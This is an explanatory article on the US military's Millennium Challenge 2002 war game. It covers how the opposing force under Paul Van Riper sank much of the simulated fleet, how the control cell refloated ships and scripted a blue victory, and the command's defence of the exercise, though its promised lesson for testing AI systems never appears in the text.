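# Millennium Challenge 2002 and its use as a lesson for testing AI systems

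## What the exercise was and how the fleet was sunk

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a US military experiment that combined a computer war game with live manoeuvres and ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. US Joint Forces Command, a since-abolished headquarters that worked on how the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines should fight together, spent two years and $250 million on it. A few days in, the players acting as the enemy, led by retired Marine Corps lieutenant general Paul Van Riper, sank much of the American fleet in about ten minutes. Joint Forces Command put most of the ships back into play, limited what the enemy could do, and scripted the rest of the exercise so that the American side would win. People still cite the episode when they argue about how to test a plan against an opponent who is trying to beat it, and lately they have cited it in arguments about testing AI systems.

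### Scale, players and rules

Congress had ordered the exercise to explore the problems that US forces would face after 2010 at the "operational level" of war, meaning the conduct of whole campaigns, according to the mandate quoted in *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015). General William "Buck" Kernan, who headed the command, and Major General Dean Cash, who ran its experiments, gave more detail at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September 2002 (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Kernan said Congress wanted live forces and simulation in the same event, and wanted the services to run their own experiments inside it. About 13,500 service members took part, at nine live training sites and 17 simulation sites. The command linked 42 of the services' existing models and simulations into one system to connect them.

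Most of the fleet was simulated, including the carrier that Van Riper attacked. *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet Final Reconstruction and Analysis Report* (Gallup, Schacher and Jensen, 2003), which covers the Navy's part of the exercise, lists two carrier battle groups and two amphibious ready groups (the ships that carry marines and land them) on the American side. It lists only eight live ships: two destroyers, two submarines, two experimental high-speed vessels, an amphibious assault ship and a command ship.

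Blue, the American side, had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Red, the enemy, had 90 under Van Riper; official documents call it the opposing force, or OPFOR. A separate staff, the control cell, ran the game under Gary Luck, a retired Army general. It set the rules, watched both sides and decided what each action had achieved, which is called adjudication. The computers might record that several missiles had hit a ship, but the control cell decided whether the ship was lost, and it could depart from the models' results.

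Many accounts call Van Riper's players a "red team", the usual term for people assigned to attack a plan, system or organisation to find its weaknesses. Cash objected to that usage, telling reporters that an opposing force fights the other side's troops, while a red team attacks the idea itself and starts work on the day someone first writes it down. The distinction is fair, but it is less clear in this exercise because Blue's troops were fighting with untested ideas, so anyone who beat them was also finding fault with the ideas.

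### The concepts and the scenario

The exercise mainly tested rapid decisive operations, a way of fighting intended to end conflicts much sooner than before. Cash traced the idea to General Shelton, who as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for months-long operations to be cut to weeks. According to the summary of the command's final report, which the Hoover Institution hosts, the experiment was meant to assess whether a joint task force could fight this way within the decade.

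Much of the speed was supposed to come from prediction. Under a second concept, effects-based operations, commanders choose each action by its expected effect on the enemy as a whole. The action might be an air strike, diplomacy, propaganda or financial pressure. During the exercise, blue targeted the red commander's wealthy backers and his oil revenue. To plan this way, a staff has to forecast how the enemy will respond to one action and then to the next.

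Operational net assessment, the tool for making the forecast, was a database with added analysis that treated the enemy as a set of connected military, political, economic and social systems. Cash described the product as a matrix of causes and effects in which a planner could look up an action and see what would follow. Before the exercise started, Garamone (2002) reported in *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* that Kernan wanted the United States to know more about an adversary "than he knows about himself". Given that goal, a successful surprise attack would be a worse result than the loss of some simulated ships.

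The scenario was set in 2007 in a country called Red, which lay along a strait vital to the oil trade. A rogue general had seized islands from a neighbour and interrupted oil shipments. He had chemical and biological weapons, sheltered several terrorist groups, and controlled over half the country in defiance of a weak central government. Participants widely assumed that Red represented Iraq or Iran. Training ranges in the American south-west stood in for its territory, and four islands off Southern California, including Santa Catalina, stood in for the disputed islands. Blue's job was to reopen the strait and deal with the weapons. Van Riper played the general and a diplomat played the head of Red's government, and the two men hid their intentions from each other.

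### From ultimatum to attack

The fullest account of what came next is Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a 21-page report dated 12 August, three days before the exercise formally ended. The Pentagon kept it secret for 22 years. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group in Washington, announced its partial release on 1 November 2024. The report is one participant's view, written in some anger, but Van Riper wrote it within about two weeks of the attack and gave dates.

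On 23 July, the day before the official start, blue sent Red's government a demarche, a formal diplomatic demand. Blue warned that US forces would use "all necessary means" to stop a list of actions by the general's forces. Van Riper replied on 24 July. The next document, a "Declaration of the Gulf Partnership" dated 25 July, had eight provisions and a deadline of 10 a.m. Eastern time on 27 July. Zenko calls it an ultimatum and says its last point was surrender. Van Riper thought blue planned to attack at the deadline.

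He had other reasons to think war was coming. The real US government had been announcing a policy of pre-emption since June 2002, and he thought rapid decisive operations posed an obvious danger to any country that let the Americans move first. Blue had already massed forces inside the Gulf. He tried twice to open talks, without success. On 26 July he flew a rehearsal with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, keeping them over land, and blue did not react. Early on 27 July he watched a second amphibious group come through the strait. He wrote that at that point he "saw no option except to strike Blue first".

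In Zenko's slightly different version, Van Riper decides to strike as soon as a carrier group steams into the Gulf. Van Riper himself reported that the carrier group was already in the Gulf when play began, and that the last thing he saw before attacking was the amphibious ships. His report is the better guide to the sequence because he was describing his own decision soon after making it.

He relied on old methods to keep the strike secret. Blue was well known to be able to intercept electronic messages, so he used radio only for routine administration and urgent tactical messages. Couriers carried the most sensitive orders, and control towers signalled to aircraft preparing for take-off with flashing lights instead of the usual radio. He also gave subordinates an aim and left the method to them, which he described as being "in command and out of control". This reduced the number of messages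 they needed to send.

Blue had some warning. Van Riper quotes an intelligence summary dated 15 July that described red's flights over water as consistent with training for a nearly simultaneous missile attack, from the surface and the air, on a major US ship. He adds that blue's net assessment database described how he communicated. Cash, who could see both sides' play, knew the attack was coming and wondered why blue's staff did not. Bell apparently sensed it, but his staff, according to Cash, had "absolutely no idea".

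Red struck on 27 July. Gallup and colleagues identify the targets as the *Abraham Lincoln* carrier battle group and the *Tarawa* amphibious group. Zenko describes a barrage of missiles from launchers on land, commercial ships and aircraft flying low in radio silence, while speedboats loaded with explosives made suicide runs at the fleet. The missiles overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system the Navy uses to track and intercept incoming fire. Bell said red had "sunk my damn navy". Van Riper told Zenko that "the whole thing was over in five, maybe ten minutes".

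It seems the fleet was sunk mainly by missiles, though popular retellings often credit the speedboats. In his report, Van Riper lists small boats alongside the fishing fleet, pirates, mini-submarines and captured freighters, and writes that all of these "had minimal effects". At the September briefing, a reporter told Kernan that Van Riper blamed cruise missiles for most of the naval losses, and Kernan said this was possible.

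### How many ships

Published totals of ships sunk differ. The lowest figure in the press is 16, which OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* quotes from the newsletter *Inside the Pentagon*. Zenko gives 19, as does Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the *Washington Post* article about the declassified report. The control cell's ruling was far lower than either figure.

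| Account | Ships lost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Inside the Pentagon*, quoted by OODA Loop | 16 | The entire simulated fleet of warships and amphibious vessels |
| Zenko | 19 | Ships sunk, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships |
| Control cell's ruling, in Van Riper's report | 4 | Ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship |

The gap between 16 and 19 may come partly from writers counting both destroyed ships and ships merely out of action as "sunk". Van Riper's report has a table that separates the two, based on damage assessments by a retired Navy officer with 30 years in surface warfare. Because a simulation fault had kept blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft, the officer later threw out every hit from those missiles and redid the assessment. The total fell by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

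Whether the true figure was 16 or 19 makes little difference. Van Riper wrote that the control cell had "re-engineered" the figure of four, working back from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (JTF stands for joint task force, here Bell's command). He doesn't say whom he is quoting, and he was hardly a neutral witness, but Kernan's own recollection supports his account. Asked in September whether the fleet had been sunk, Kernan answered, "True, it was."

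### The ships come back, and Van Riper steps aside

Luck telephoned Kernan and told him that Van Riper had "just slimed all of the ships". Kernan told the control cell to refloat them because live troops were waiting to carry out landings that depended on the fleet. Refloating meant recording ships in the ruling as fully operational, or in a few cases as damaged, after the retired officer had judged them destroyed or out of action. Those ships then continued in the exercise.

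According to the Navy's reconstruction, the exercise then continued without a reset, although it is often said to have started over. Jones writes that officials paused it, refloated the ships and restarted, and Van Riper, according to OODA Loop's excerpt, had expected the stage to be "reset" for another round. In the timeline by Gallup and colleagues, however, the fighting continues from 27 July, with blue hunting red's naval forces and bombing its command posts until 29 July and landing troops on 30 July. The timeline also includes three blue destroyers sunk, which must have happened after the first attack, because the ruling on that attack had left every major warship afloat. Gallup and colleagues complain that the way the exercise ran worked against "resetting conditions for multiple iterations", which they would have liked as analysts. So red never got to try its opening again from a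 clean start, and blue fought on knowing what red had done. Zenko reports that Bell's force applied the lessons and fended off red's later attacks.

On 29 July the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and sending instructions to red's chief of staff. Van Riper told his players to follow the chief of staff's orders and, six days into the exercise, gave up command. Contrary to some accounts that he walked out, he stayed for the remaining 17 days as an adviser, which is why his report covers events well into August.

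### Timeline

The dates below come from Van Riper's report and from Gallup and colleagues, with the change of command from Zenko.

- 23 July: Blue delivers its demarche to Red's government.
- 24 July: The exercise officially begins. Van Riper answers the demarche.
- 25 July: Blue and its regional partners issue the eight-point declaration.
- 26 July: Red rehearses its air attack over land.
- 27 July: Red attacks the *Abraham Lincoln* and *Tarawa* groups.
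- 28 July: The control cell changes the rules for night-time play, and does so again the next day.
- 29 July: The exercise director starts directing red's forces through the chief of staff, and refuses Van Riper permission to use chemical weapons. At about this point Van Riper gives up command.
- 30 July: Blue carries out its land assault on red's weapons sites.
- 2 August: Blue's main effort returns to the sea, to get oil tankers through the strait.
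- 5 August: The control cell has red surrender two of the four disputed islands. The Navy's part of the experiment ends.
- 9 August: The red commander dies in a scripted special operations raid.
- 12 August: Van Riper dates his report.
- 15 August: The exercise ends.

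## The case that the test was rigged

Van Riper had expected a reset, so he could accept that the ships came back. He objected to what the control cell did to red afterwards, and to the likelihood that the command would present the results as evidence for its concepts.

He began his report with the command's own planning documents. The exercise directive stated that the purpose was to "demonstrate and assess" rapid decisive operations, and the analysis plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, a list that omits rejection. Kernan did tell reporters in July, according to Garamone, that he expected most of the things on trial to work but some to fail. The command planned to report to Congress that autumn.

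### Unified Vision and the promise of free play

Van Riper's distrust went back to Unified Vision 2001, an experiment the command ran in May 2001 with Central Command and Special Operations Command. The scenario was a major regional threat from the Middle East. *Pre-9-11 Exercise Forecasted First War of 21st Century* (Garamone, 2002) quotes an official from the office that wrote the scenario: "Nostradamus couldn't have nailed the first battle of the next war any closer". The Pentagon's news service published the article on 30 July 2002, during Millennium Challenge.

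Van Riper remembered the experiment differently. He had played a landlocked regional power with 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. At a crucial point the control cell told him that blue had destroyed all 21. Zenko reports that blue's commander had never known where they were. The control cell assumed that future American radar and sensors would find them, so the experiment could not show whether blue could find them. The command then told Congress that Unified Vision had corroborated effects-based operations. When Van Riper protested, the command promised him that "next year will be a free play and honest exercise".

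A former member of the command's experimentation staff gives another reason for Van Riper's anger in a comment under Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), a blog post that reprints much of the *Army Times* coverage. According to the comment, the command's Unified Vision literature had attributed supportive remarks to Van Riper that he had not made. A blog comment is weak evidence, but it fits what Van Riper told Zenko, that he feared "another press release with my name on it".

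On 18 July 2002, six days before the exercise began, Kernan made the promise to reporters in words he later regretted: "This is free play. The OPFOR has the ability to win here."

### Limits in the design and the first days

Red's players had to document every capability they asked for, and Van Riper thought the standard of proof was high. Blue, however, had weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field by 2007, the year of the scenario. These included an airborne laser and a version of the Navy's Standard Missile that could hit ballistic missiles. The first 50 of these interceptors were due in 2008, but blue fired 117 during the exercise. Van Riper wrote that "absolutely no conclusions" should follow from the success of blue's missile defence.

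Blue also entered the Gulf unopposed. Red had planned to lay mines and to fire on US ships from unidentified merchant vessels in the 17 days between the last preparatory stage and the start of play. The control cell refused to allow this because blue's staff could not revise its plan of operations in that time. Once play began, red asked for terrorists to shoot down a civilian airliner under contract to the US military on 27 July, and a tanker aircraft on 28 July. The control cell refused both requests. It said the airliner could not be shot down because real operations left too little memory on the computer tracking blue's deployment for anyone to stop or change the run.

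Other limits came from how the staff had built and manned the simulation. Red could launch ballistic missiles only in set time windows and with advance notice, because the models depended on links to real-world systems. Red could not start any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because the control cell did not have enough people to run the game around the clock. The control cell rewrote the night rule at 5:17 p.m. on 28 July and again at 3:40 a.m. on 29 July. Zenko describes the rule as a ban on attacks by either side, but under the second rewrite, the rule for land combat was that "red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may".

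Some of the bias came from assumptions. The control cell's intelligence staff at first assumed that once blue had bombed red's main communications, red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which blue could intercept. They changed their minds only after detailed briefings on how red actually communicated.

### The air defences on 29 July

The clearest case is the landing of 30 July, because Van Riper copied the control cell's messages about it into his report.

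He expected the first wave of marines to arrive in V-22 Ospreys, which take off like helicopters and fly like planes. The Marines would not field the Osprey for another five years. Its two 38-foot propellers made it easy to see even on crude radar, and red planned to shoot the aircraft down with surface-to-air missiles. Blue had to destroy those missiles before the landing could work, and by 29 July it had not destroyed enough.

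The exercise director, Air Force Brigadier General Jim Smith, had live paratroopers and marines waiting. He said he stepped in because blue had "not set conditions for conducting forcible entry operations", meaning landings against resistance. Van Riper gave his staff their instructions that morning, then found his chief of staff, George Utter, passing on different ones from Smith. Utter, a retired Army colonel, worked full-time for the command, so Smith was his boss outside the exercise too. Van Riper told the *Army Times* that he gave up command to spare Utter the conflict.

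At 4:10 p.m. the control cell sent red's simulation operators a list of its surviving anti-aircraft and coastal missiles, noting which had their radars on. A battery is easier to find when its radar is on. In the first phase, red would keep its radars on for 13 hours and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If those strikes did not clear the way, the operators would turn the remaining batteries off during the next two hours. A second message, at 8:32 p.m., said they would probably have to switch off a battery at Ajo, an Arizona town standing in for part of red's territory, because it lay close to the paratroopers' route. The control cell was also "aligning numbers on the objectives" to set the ratio of attackers to defenders. Zenko adds that the control cell forbade red to fire on the V-22s or C-130 transport planes.

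After those orders the landing could hardly fail, so its success doesn't show whether blue could have got through red's defences or whether the V-22s would have survived. The troops still got their practice, and the exercise could still show whether communications equipment let a commander run an operation like this while travelling, since that didn't depend on red fighting back. Kernan reported at the September briefing that the joint force commander had kept in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders from a C-17 aircraft, and lost contact for only about 15 minutes while moving to a ship.

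The same orders weakened some of the evidence against blue. Van Riper faulted blue's staff for worrying about long-range SA-20 missiles on the night of 30 July, after earlier strikes had destroyed them all. But by then the control cell was manually choosing which batteries to switch off, and blue's analysts may have had no good way to tell those batteries from destroyed ones.

### Chemical weapons, the islands and the general

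Also on 29 July, Van Riper said that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, the next day if blue invaded the mainland. Smith refused, saying this did not suit the "persona" written for the red general. Van Riper wrote in his report that the persona he had been given clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons in exactly that case. Utter asked again on 1 August, and the control cell refused again, this time saying that blue's response would require a higher security classification than the exercise had. Two days later blue's senior mentor, the title Van Riper held on red's side, took control of where red kept its chemical weapons.

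On 5 August blue's planners concluded that they could not gather enough force to take the four disputed islands. The control cell told red to script a surrender on two of them, so that blue would have to plan and carry out an attack on only the other two. Van Riper offered three explanations for the shortfall. The designers might have made red too strong, the models might have left red with more troops than it should have had, or operational net assessment might have failed to show blue where to concentrate its forces earlier. Only the last would count against the concepts, and the scripted surrender made it harder to find out which explanation was right.

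The hunt for the red general followed the same pattern. Red's players entered his position in the simulation from 1 August, and blue's surveillance did not find him. From 5 August a script set his location each day, until blue's special forces killed him in a planned raid on 9 August.

An earlier operation gives the best support for Van Riper's central complaint. Blue planned a raid on a terrorist group called Black Star, and at a review on 1 August Bell cited it as a sign that net assessment worked. But a special operations team inside the control cell had passed the information for the raid straight to blue's staff, without it coming from the net assessment database. Van Riper wrote that the control cell later "reverse-engineered" the operation to tie it to the database. Counting the raid in favour of net assessment would therefore credit the tool with information the referees had supplied.

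### How Van Riper graded the limits

Van Riper ended each paragraph on a limit with a bold, bracketed remark on how much that limit would affect an assessment of the concepts, which is a separate question from how unfair the limit was to red. The table gives a selection.

| Limit or intervention | Effect on the assessment, in Van Riper's judgement |
|---|---|
| Simulated news coverage biased towards blue | Minor |
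| No computer model of blue or neutral infrastructure | Minor |
| Changes to the night rules on 28 and 29 July | Minimal |
| Protection of blue's deployment before the start | Moderate |
| Surrender of two islands, taken alone | Moderate |
| Refusal to let terrorists shoot down blue's aircraft | Moderate to significant |
| Ban on red starting attacks at night | Significant |
| Set launch windows for ballistic missiles | Significant |
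| Refusal of chemical weapons | Significant |
| Loss of a thinking enemy commander from 29 July | Very significant |
| Scripted location of the red general | Very significant |
| All the scripting taken together | Very significant |

He gave the top grade only to scripting and to the loss of an opponent who could make his own choices. He did not grade the refloating of the ships on this scale, but he warned that an assessment based on the computer results would differ from one based on the control cell's rulings. He said this gap persisted throughout the exercise, on land and in the air as well.

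The low grades make the report more believable, since someone who only wanted to discredit the exercise could easily have called the biased news coverage serious. Still, he called the grades "subjective evaluations" and did not define what separated one from the next. He also saw only red's side during play. He marked the exercise down heavily for a near-total lack of blue propaganda and other information operations, but control staff told him afterwards that blue had carried out many and that the products had never reached red. That failure to reach red is a fault in the exercise, but it doesn't show that blue neglected this part of the concept.

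He concluded from this that Millennium Challenge could "only be presented as a training exercise", which had perhaps helped to develop some procedures. He excluded the services' own experiments and the technical initiatives from this judgment because red had no way of observing them. He also thought that blue had failed by its own standard, even with the help it received. Blue needed 23 days to bring in enough forces and begin its offensive, and red still held the southern mainland at the end. Zenko judges blue more favorably, writing that it achieved most of its campaign objectives, including control of the shipping lanes.

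Before the exercise, Van Riper had complained for years that too many people in the Pentagon expected technology to solve every military problem, according to StrategyPage's *Peace Time* (2002). Zenko writes that Van Riper set out to win outright to expose the concepts' weaknesses, and that he doubted beforehand that the command would play fair. The former staff member who commented on the Fabius Maximus post recalls that Cash had tried to dismiss him a few months earlier, after he criticised the command's work. None of this bears much on the messages he copied out, which carry dates and times, but it matters more for the grades and for what he says about the command's motives.

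### The leak and the command's own report

On 12 August, the date on his report, Van Riper also e-mailed several colleagues to explain why he had stepped down. He wrote that the exercise was "almost entirely scripted to ensure a Blue 'win'", as Slate later quoted him, and that the way it was run had not allowed a proper assessment of the main concepts. Someone passed the e-mail to the *Army Times*, which published Sean Naylor's story on 16 August, a day after the exercise ended. Van Riper told the paper that he worried about "future forces trying to use these things" without any proper experiment behind them. That October, the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) described a precedent from before the Battle of Midway, when Japanese umpires cancelled the sinking of several carriers in a war game to avoid offending the officers who had planned the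 operation.

In Naylor's story, a command spokesman also made the claim that Van Riper had feared, saying the exercise had validated all the major concepts, according to *XI. Conclusion as to MC 02* (2006), part of an amateur study of the exercise. A retired colonel objected too, telling Naylor that his problem was with the suggestion "that we've validated them, and now it's time to pay for them". His objection is useful corroboration because he supported the concepts themselves. The command soon became more careful, and by 17 September Kernan was holding back effects-based operations and net assessment for further work.

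The strongest confirmation came from U.S. Joint Forces Command's own *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, a 752-page document that the public could not read for years. The report calls the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", which may have been true compared with Unified Vision. But in a passage Zenko quotes, it acknowledges that the control cell limited red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this "ensured a blue team operational victory". It also says that the early rule changes caused confusion and might have given blue an advantage.

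That settles most of the factual dispute in Van Riper's favour, but not when or why the outcome became fixed. He told the *Army Times* that the command "had a predetermined end", which suggests a plan from the beginning, but his report claimed only that the result was "preordained from at least 31 July". The 2006 study agrees that scripting made it impossible to test effects-based operations and net assessment, but could not show conclusively that the exercise began with a fixed result. The messages of 29 July don't settle this either, since a control cell trying to keep a live landing on schedule would have sent much the same orders as one trying to protect the concepts.

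## The command's defence, and what became of the findings

Kernan and Cash gave the command's fullest answer to Van Riper at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September 2002. Kernan called the briefing a quick look because he had not yet briefed Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, and 200 analysts were still working through more data than they had expected. He did not dispute most of what Van Riper said about the limits on red, and said that from red's side "an awful lot of what he had to say was valid". But he denied that anyone had fixed the result in advance, and he thought Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise.

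### Experiment or exercise

In Kernan's terms, an exercise trains live units in methods they already use and measures them against known standards, while an experiment tests a hypothesis about how they might fight in future. The enemy can think freely in both, but the organisers need certain events to happen to collect their data. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing 20/8* (2002) records a similar distinction made four weeks earlier by General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said that an experiment changes one condition at a time, while an exercise sets one mind against another. Millennium Challenge was both an exercise and an experiment, so when a move by Van Riper's red force would have spoiled the data, the control cell asked him not to make it.

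Kernan explained the ban on chemical weapons by pointing to the tight timetable. The services needed their aircraft for Afghanistan and for patrols at home, and the command had its C-17 transport planes for only 36 hours. In a real war, blue would have waited for the chemicals to clear or landed somewhere else, but the exercise had neither the time nor the spare training grounds. Sarin, the agent Van Riper had asked for, evaporates fairly quickly, but the 36-hour window didn't allow for even a short delay. This is a better reason than the red general's "persona", which the control cell had cited at the time and Cash cited again at the same briefing.

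Kernan added that Van Riper had not wanted to know about such constraints. Van Riper's report, published by the National Security Archive, confirms that technicians had cut his computer off from the control cell's data. He needed that separation to play an honest enemy, so it is hard to fault him for not wanting to know. A minute later, Kernan also said that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things".

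More seriously, Millennium Challenge was a poor experiment by Pace's own definition. It covered 11 concepts, 27 joint initiatives, 46 service initiatives and 22 questions from commanders in one run, so nobody could change one condition at a time. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2002) noted that the Pentagon called the event a war game, an exercise and an experiment, "often in the same paragraph". It added that much of the play amounted to a briefing followed by a discussion of what the enemy might do.

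Cash's distinction between an opposing force and a red team strengthens the command's defence. He said he wanted his concepts to fail and worked hard to make them fail, so that his staff could record why and try to fix the fault. On this view, most of the attack on the ideas should have come earlier, in the workshops and smaller experiments held before the main event. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), by an analyst at the command, counts 23 of these workshops and 16 of these experiments.

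Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, remember the earlier testing very differently. Both men had served on the Defense Adaptive Red Team, a Pentagon group that supported the exercise. They write that independent analysts found such serious problems in the smaller trials that they recommended scrapping the concepts, and that the command then got rid of the analysts. They cite no document to support this. Cash said that some ideas had failed and been dropped, but named none.

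### How the simulation exposed the fleet

Kernan's most substantial point about the sinking was that the simulation had put the fleet too close to shore for its defences to work. The live ships for the landing had to use fixed training lanes off California, to keep clear of commercial traffic, and the lanes brought them close to the shore. The linked computer models could not treat the live and simulated ships separately, so when the live ships came in, the simulation moved the simulated fleet to the same place. The Navy would normally have kept those ships over the horizon, but they were now in plain view of the coast. Kernan said that nobody had thought of this beforehand, and that Van Riper attacked at about that time.

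The second fault came from the Navy's model, which programmers had designed for conventional war on the open sea. The scenario filled the water and sky with merchant ships and airliners. As soon as operators turned on the fleet's automatic self-defence systems, they began attacking the civilian traffic, so the operators switched that part of the model off. Navy officers complained to Kernan, "We never fight this way."

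These faults make the loss figures a poor guide to how a real fleet would fare. Van Riper's report addresses only part of the objection. Its correction for air-launched missiles saved one ship, but did not move the fleet back out to sea or turn on its other defences. Neither Kernan nor Van Riper reported a rerun that did. It is also unclear how much of the loss was due to defences being switched off. Kernan said only that "some" systems were off, and Zenko writes that red's missiles overwhelmed the Aegis system, which suggests that at least some of the fleet's defences were working.

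The Navy's analysts could not have settled the matter from their own data. Gallup and colleagues complain that they could not see enough of the simulation's physics, such as what determined whether a weapon destroyed its target. They also describe weaknesses unrelated to the ships' positions. The system that matched weapons to targets had no conventional arms to use against small boats, and players fired Harpoon anti-ship missiles at motor whaleboats.

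A reporter asked Cash whether fighting in crowded coastal waters was exactly what the Navy had said it wanted to practise. Cash thought this unfair because of the modelling faults. But blue had to reopen a strait, which it could not have done with every ship far out at sea. A better simulation would have let the Navy choose when and how its ships came in, but they would still have been in danger.

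### Was the sinking a real finding?

More importantly, Cash also conceded that operational net assessment "was supposed to allow us to see all, know all" and that "obviously, it failed". The control cell had foreseen the attack, but blue's staff had not. The simulation faults do not explain this, because they affected what the missiles did after launch, and the staff's job was to foresee the launch. If anything, the staff had more reason to worry because their ships had suddenly appeared off an enemy coast.

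The control cell could see both sides, so it is unfair to judge blue by what the cell foresaw. But blue's own intelligence summary described red's practice flights, and Bell had sensed an attack coming. Cash credited Bell's hunch to the new network that let commanders talk almost continuously, and he counted this as a success for that part of the experiment. He also blamed the command for telling the staff to use new tools without changing the way they planned.

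Net assessment failed a second time, in a case that did not involve ships. Blue bombed a site that held chemical or biological weapons, using a munition suited to what the planners believed was there. The site also held something else, which the strike would have spread, killing civilians. Kernan blamed a specialist who chose the munition without all the available information. Cash asked why the net assessment had given no warning. This failure and the surprise attack are fairly good evidence that net assessment could not yet do what its promoters had promised. Neither event is much help in estimating how many ships a real missile attack would sink.

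### Was it right to restore the fleet?

Pace gave the best-known argument for bringing destroyed forces back, in reply to a reporter who had raised the case of the Strykers, the Army's new armoured vehicles, rather than the fleet. The reporter had watched red ambush several Strykers and the controllers then revive most of them. Pace said this was routine. If "PFC Pace" died on the first day, the Army could leave him sitting in the desert for 13 days or put him back in and get "13 more days worth of experiment" out of him.

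The argument also applies to ships, since the live landings depended on them. Kernan told Zenko, "I didn't have a lot of choice." Zenko defended the decision again when Jones interviewed him. Van Riper had never objected to a restart as such, so there is little dispute about it.

The control cell's ruling that red had sunk only four ships is harder to defend. A referee can record a loss in full and then restore the ships for the next event, so the training schedule was no reason to understate the loss. According to Jones, an adjudicator decided that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in real warfare, and Kernan told Van Riper that the enemy would never have done what he did. These explanations were weaker than the schedule, because an opponent who may do only what the planners expect cannot reveal much about their plans.

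Anderson and Dilegge go further, saying that the control cell restored the fleet several times, took capabilities away from red each time, and broke a promise to note the earlier results in the analysis. The last charge looks too strong. Zenko found that the command's final report did describe how red caught blue off guard, although Jones quotes the report as rating the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful".

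Kernan said he would have preferred to try the concepts first in simulation, where the staff could stop, reset and repeat an event until they had the data. Gallup and colleagues reached a similar view of the Navy's part. They called such experiments "minor miracles" of organisation but "not the best means for obtaining the information desired". They recommended starting with workshops, war games and tests, and running a large live experiment only if the earlier work showed a need for one.

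### Could the later play validate anything?

According to Myers, the command set out to test the hypothesis that the US force of 2007 could conduct rapid decisive operations "against a determined 2007 enemy" if a better headquarters used operational net assessment and effects-based operations. After 29 July the exercise director was giving red its orders, so blue no longer faced such an enemy and its later results could not support the hypothesis.

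Kernan admitted that the control cell had forced Bell into a risky raid on a compressed schedule, and said that winning or losing was not the point. The command wanted to see whether Bell could absorb new intelligence, decide, and get orders to his units in time. A scripted enemy can be good enough to test that, so narrower claims of this kind could still be valid.

The evidence is strongest for the standing joint force headquarters, a permanent team of about 55 planners who could form the core of a wartime command. The corps that had prepared for the exercise for 18 months left for Afghanistan in June, and Bell's corps replaced it with less than two weeks' notice. Kernan said that with the planners' help Bell's staff did in days what had previously taken weeks or months. This is a single case with no comparison group, and Kernan was not a neutral judge, but the result did not depend on how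 freely red could act.

Kernan sent only two of the four main concepts forward for approval. These were the standing headquarters and the joint interagency coordination group, which links the military with civilian departments. He held back effects-based operations and net assessment. The decision to send the coordination group forward looks doubtful. Van Riper had planned to confuse blue about whether his general and Red's government were working together, but the control cell restrained this for the first two days. It told him that blue's interagency staff were too few to cope and had other duties. During those days, the civilian side was therefore spared a problem it would have had to solve in a real crisis.

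Anderson and Dilegge used the case to draw up six rules for designing war games, and said the command had broken all of them.

| Rule | What happened in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Do not mix a seminar war game, an experiment and a live exercise | The command ran all three together, partly because Congress had asked for live forces and simulation in one event |
| Do not let people run a game that tests their own concept | Cash's office wrote the concepts and designed the experiment |
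| Do not let them run the analysis | The command analysed its own concepts and, according to Anderson and Dilegge, released no independent analysis |
| Never claim that one game has validated anything | The deputy commander said it had validated the concepts, according to Anderson and Dilegge |
| Make a major game part of a programme lasting at least a year | The command held 39 preparatory events, but Anderson and Dilegge say it ignored a rehearsal in which Van Riper led red |
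| Beware of contractors who work for the concept's developers, and of people promoting pet projects | Contractors outnumbered the command's own staff for most of its history |

The second and third rules matter most, because they would have helped even if the budget and timetable had stayed the same. The fourth also limits what Van Riper's supporters can claim. Anderson and Dilegge say that a series of games may discredit a bad concept, which implies that one lost battle in a faulty simulation cannot do so alone.

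Zenko takes a middle position. He thinks most accounts repeat Van Riper's view and leave out the demands of Congress, the unclear lines of authority and the confusion over aims, which he says together made the failings inevitable. He also says both sides arrived with their minds made up. Yet he accepts that the control cell scripted the result, and he thinks the Pentagon was determined to validate the ideas behind Rumsfeld's reforms. His account of the constraints is persuasive for the landing, which had a deadline. It is less persuasive for the hunt for the red general, whose location the control cell scripted even though no aircraft were waiting.

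### Were the findings ignored?

The command did change its mind about some things. Kernan believed effects-based operations would one day become American doctrine, but told reporters that "it ain't ready yet". Cash said that two years earlier he had imagined a "smart box" that would take in a problem and produce courses of action. He now thought the method depended much more on human judgement, and he regretted that the command had promoted net assessment as a "know-all, see-all tool". Kernan expected red teaming to be a "growth industry" in later experiments.

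Bell also changed after the exercise, which he told Zenko had been a "watershed" in the use of red teams. He estimated that he later set up at least 20 of them while commanding forces in Europe and Korea. This is Bell's own account, but he had little reason to praise the people who had sunk his fleet unless he had learned from them.

However, the command kept describing the exercise as a success. Zenko goes too far when he writes that senior officials insisted at press conferences that it had validated every major concept. Pace had warned in August against "absolute decisions or declarations" based on the outcome, and Kernan approved only two of his four main concepts. But Myers, writing in the winter of 2002–03, credited the exercise with "significant progress in validating several new concepts" and never mentioned the loss of the fleet. He said that the concept of effects-based operations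 needed revamping, yet he also thought it would be ready for doctrine writers to review in the near term.

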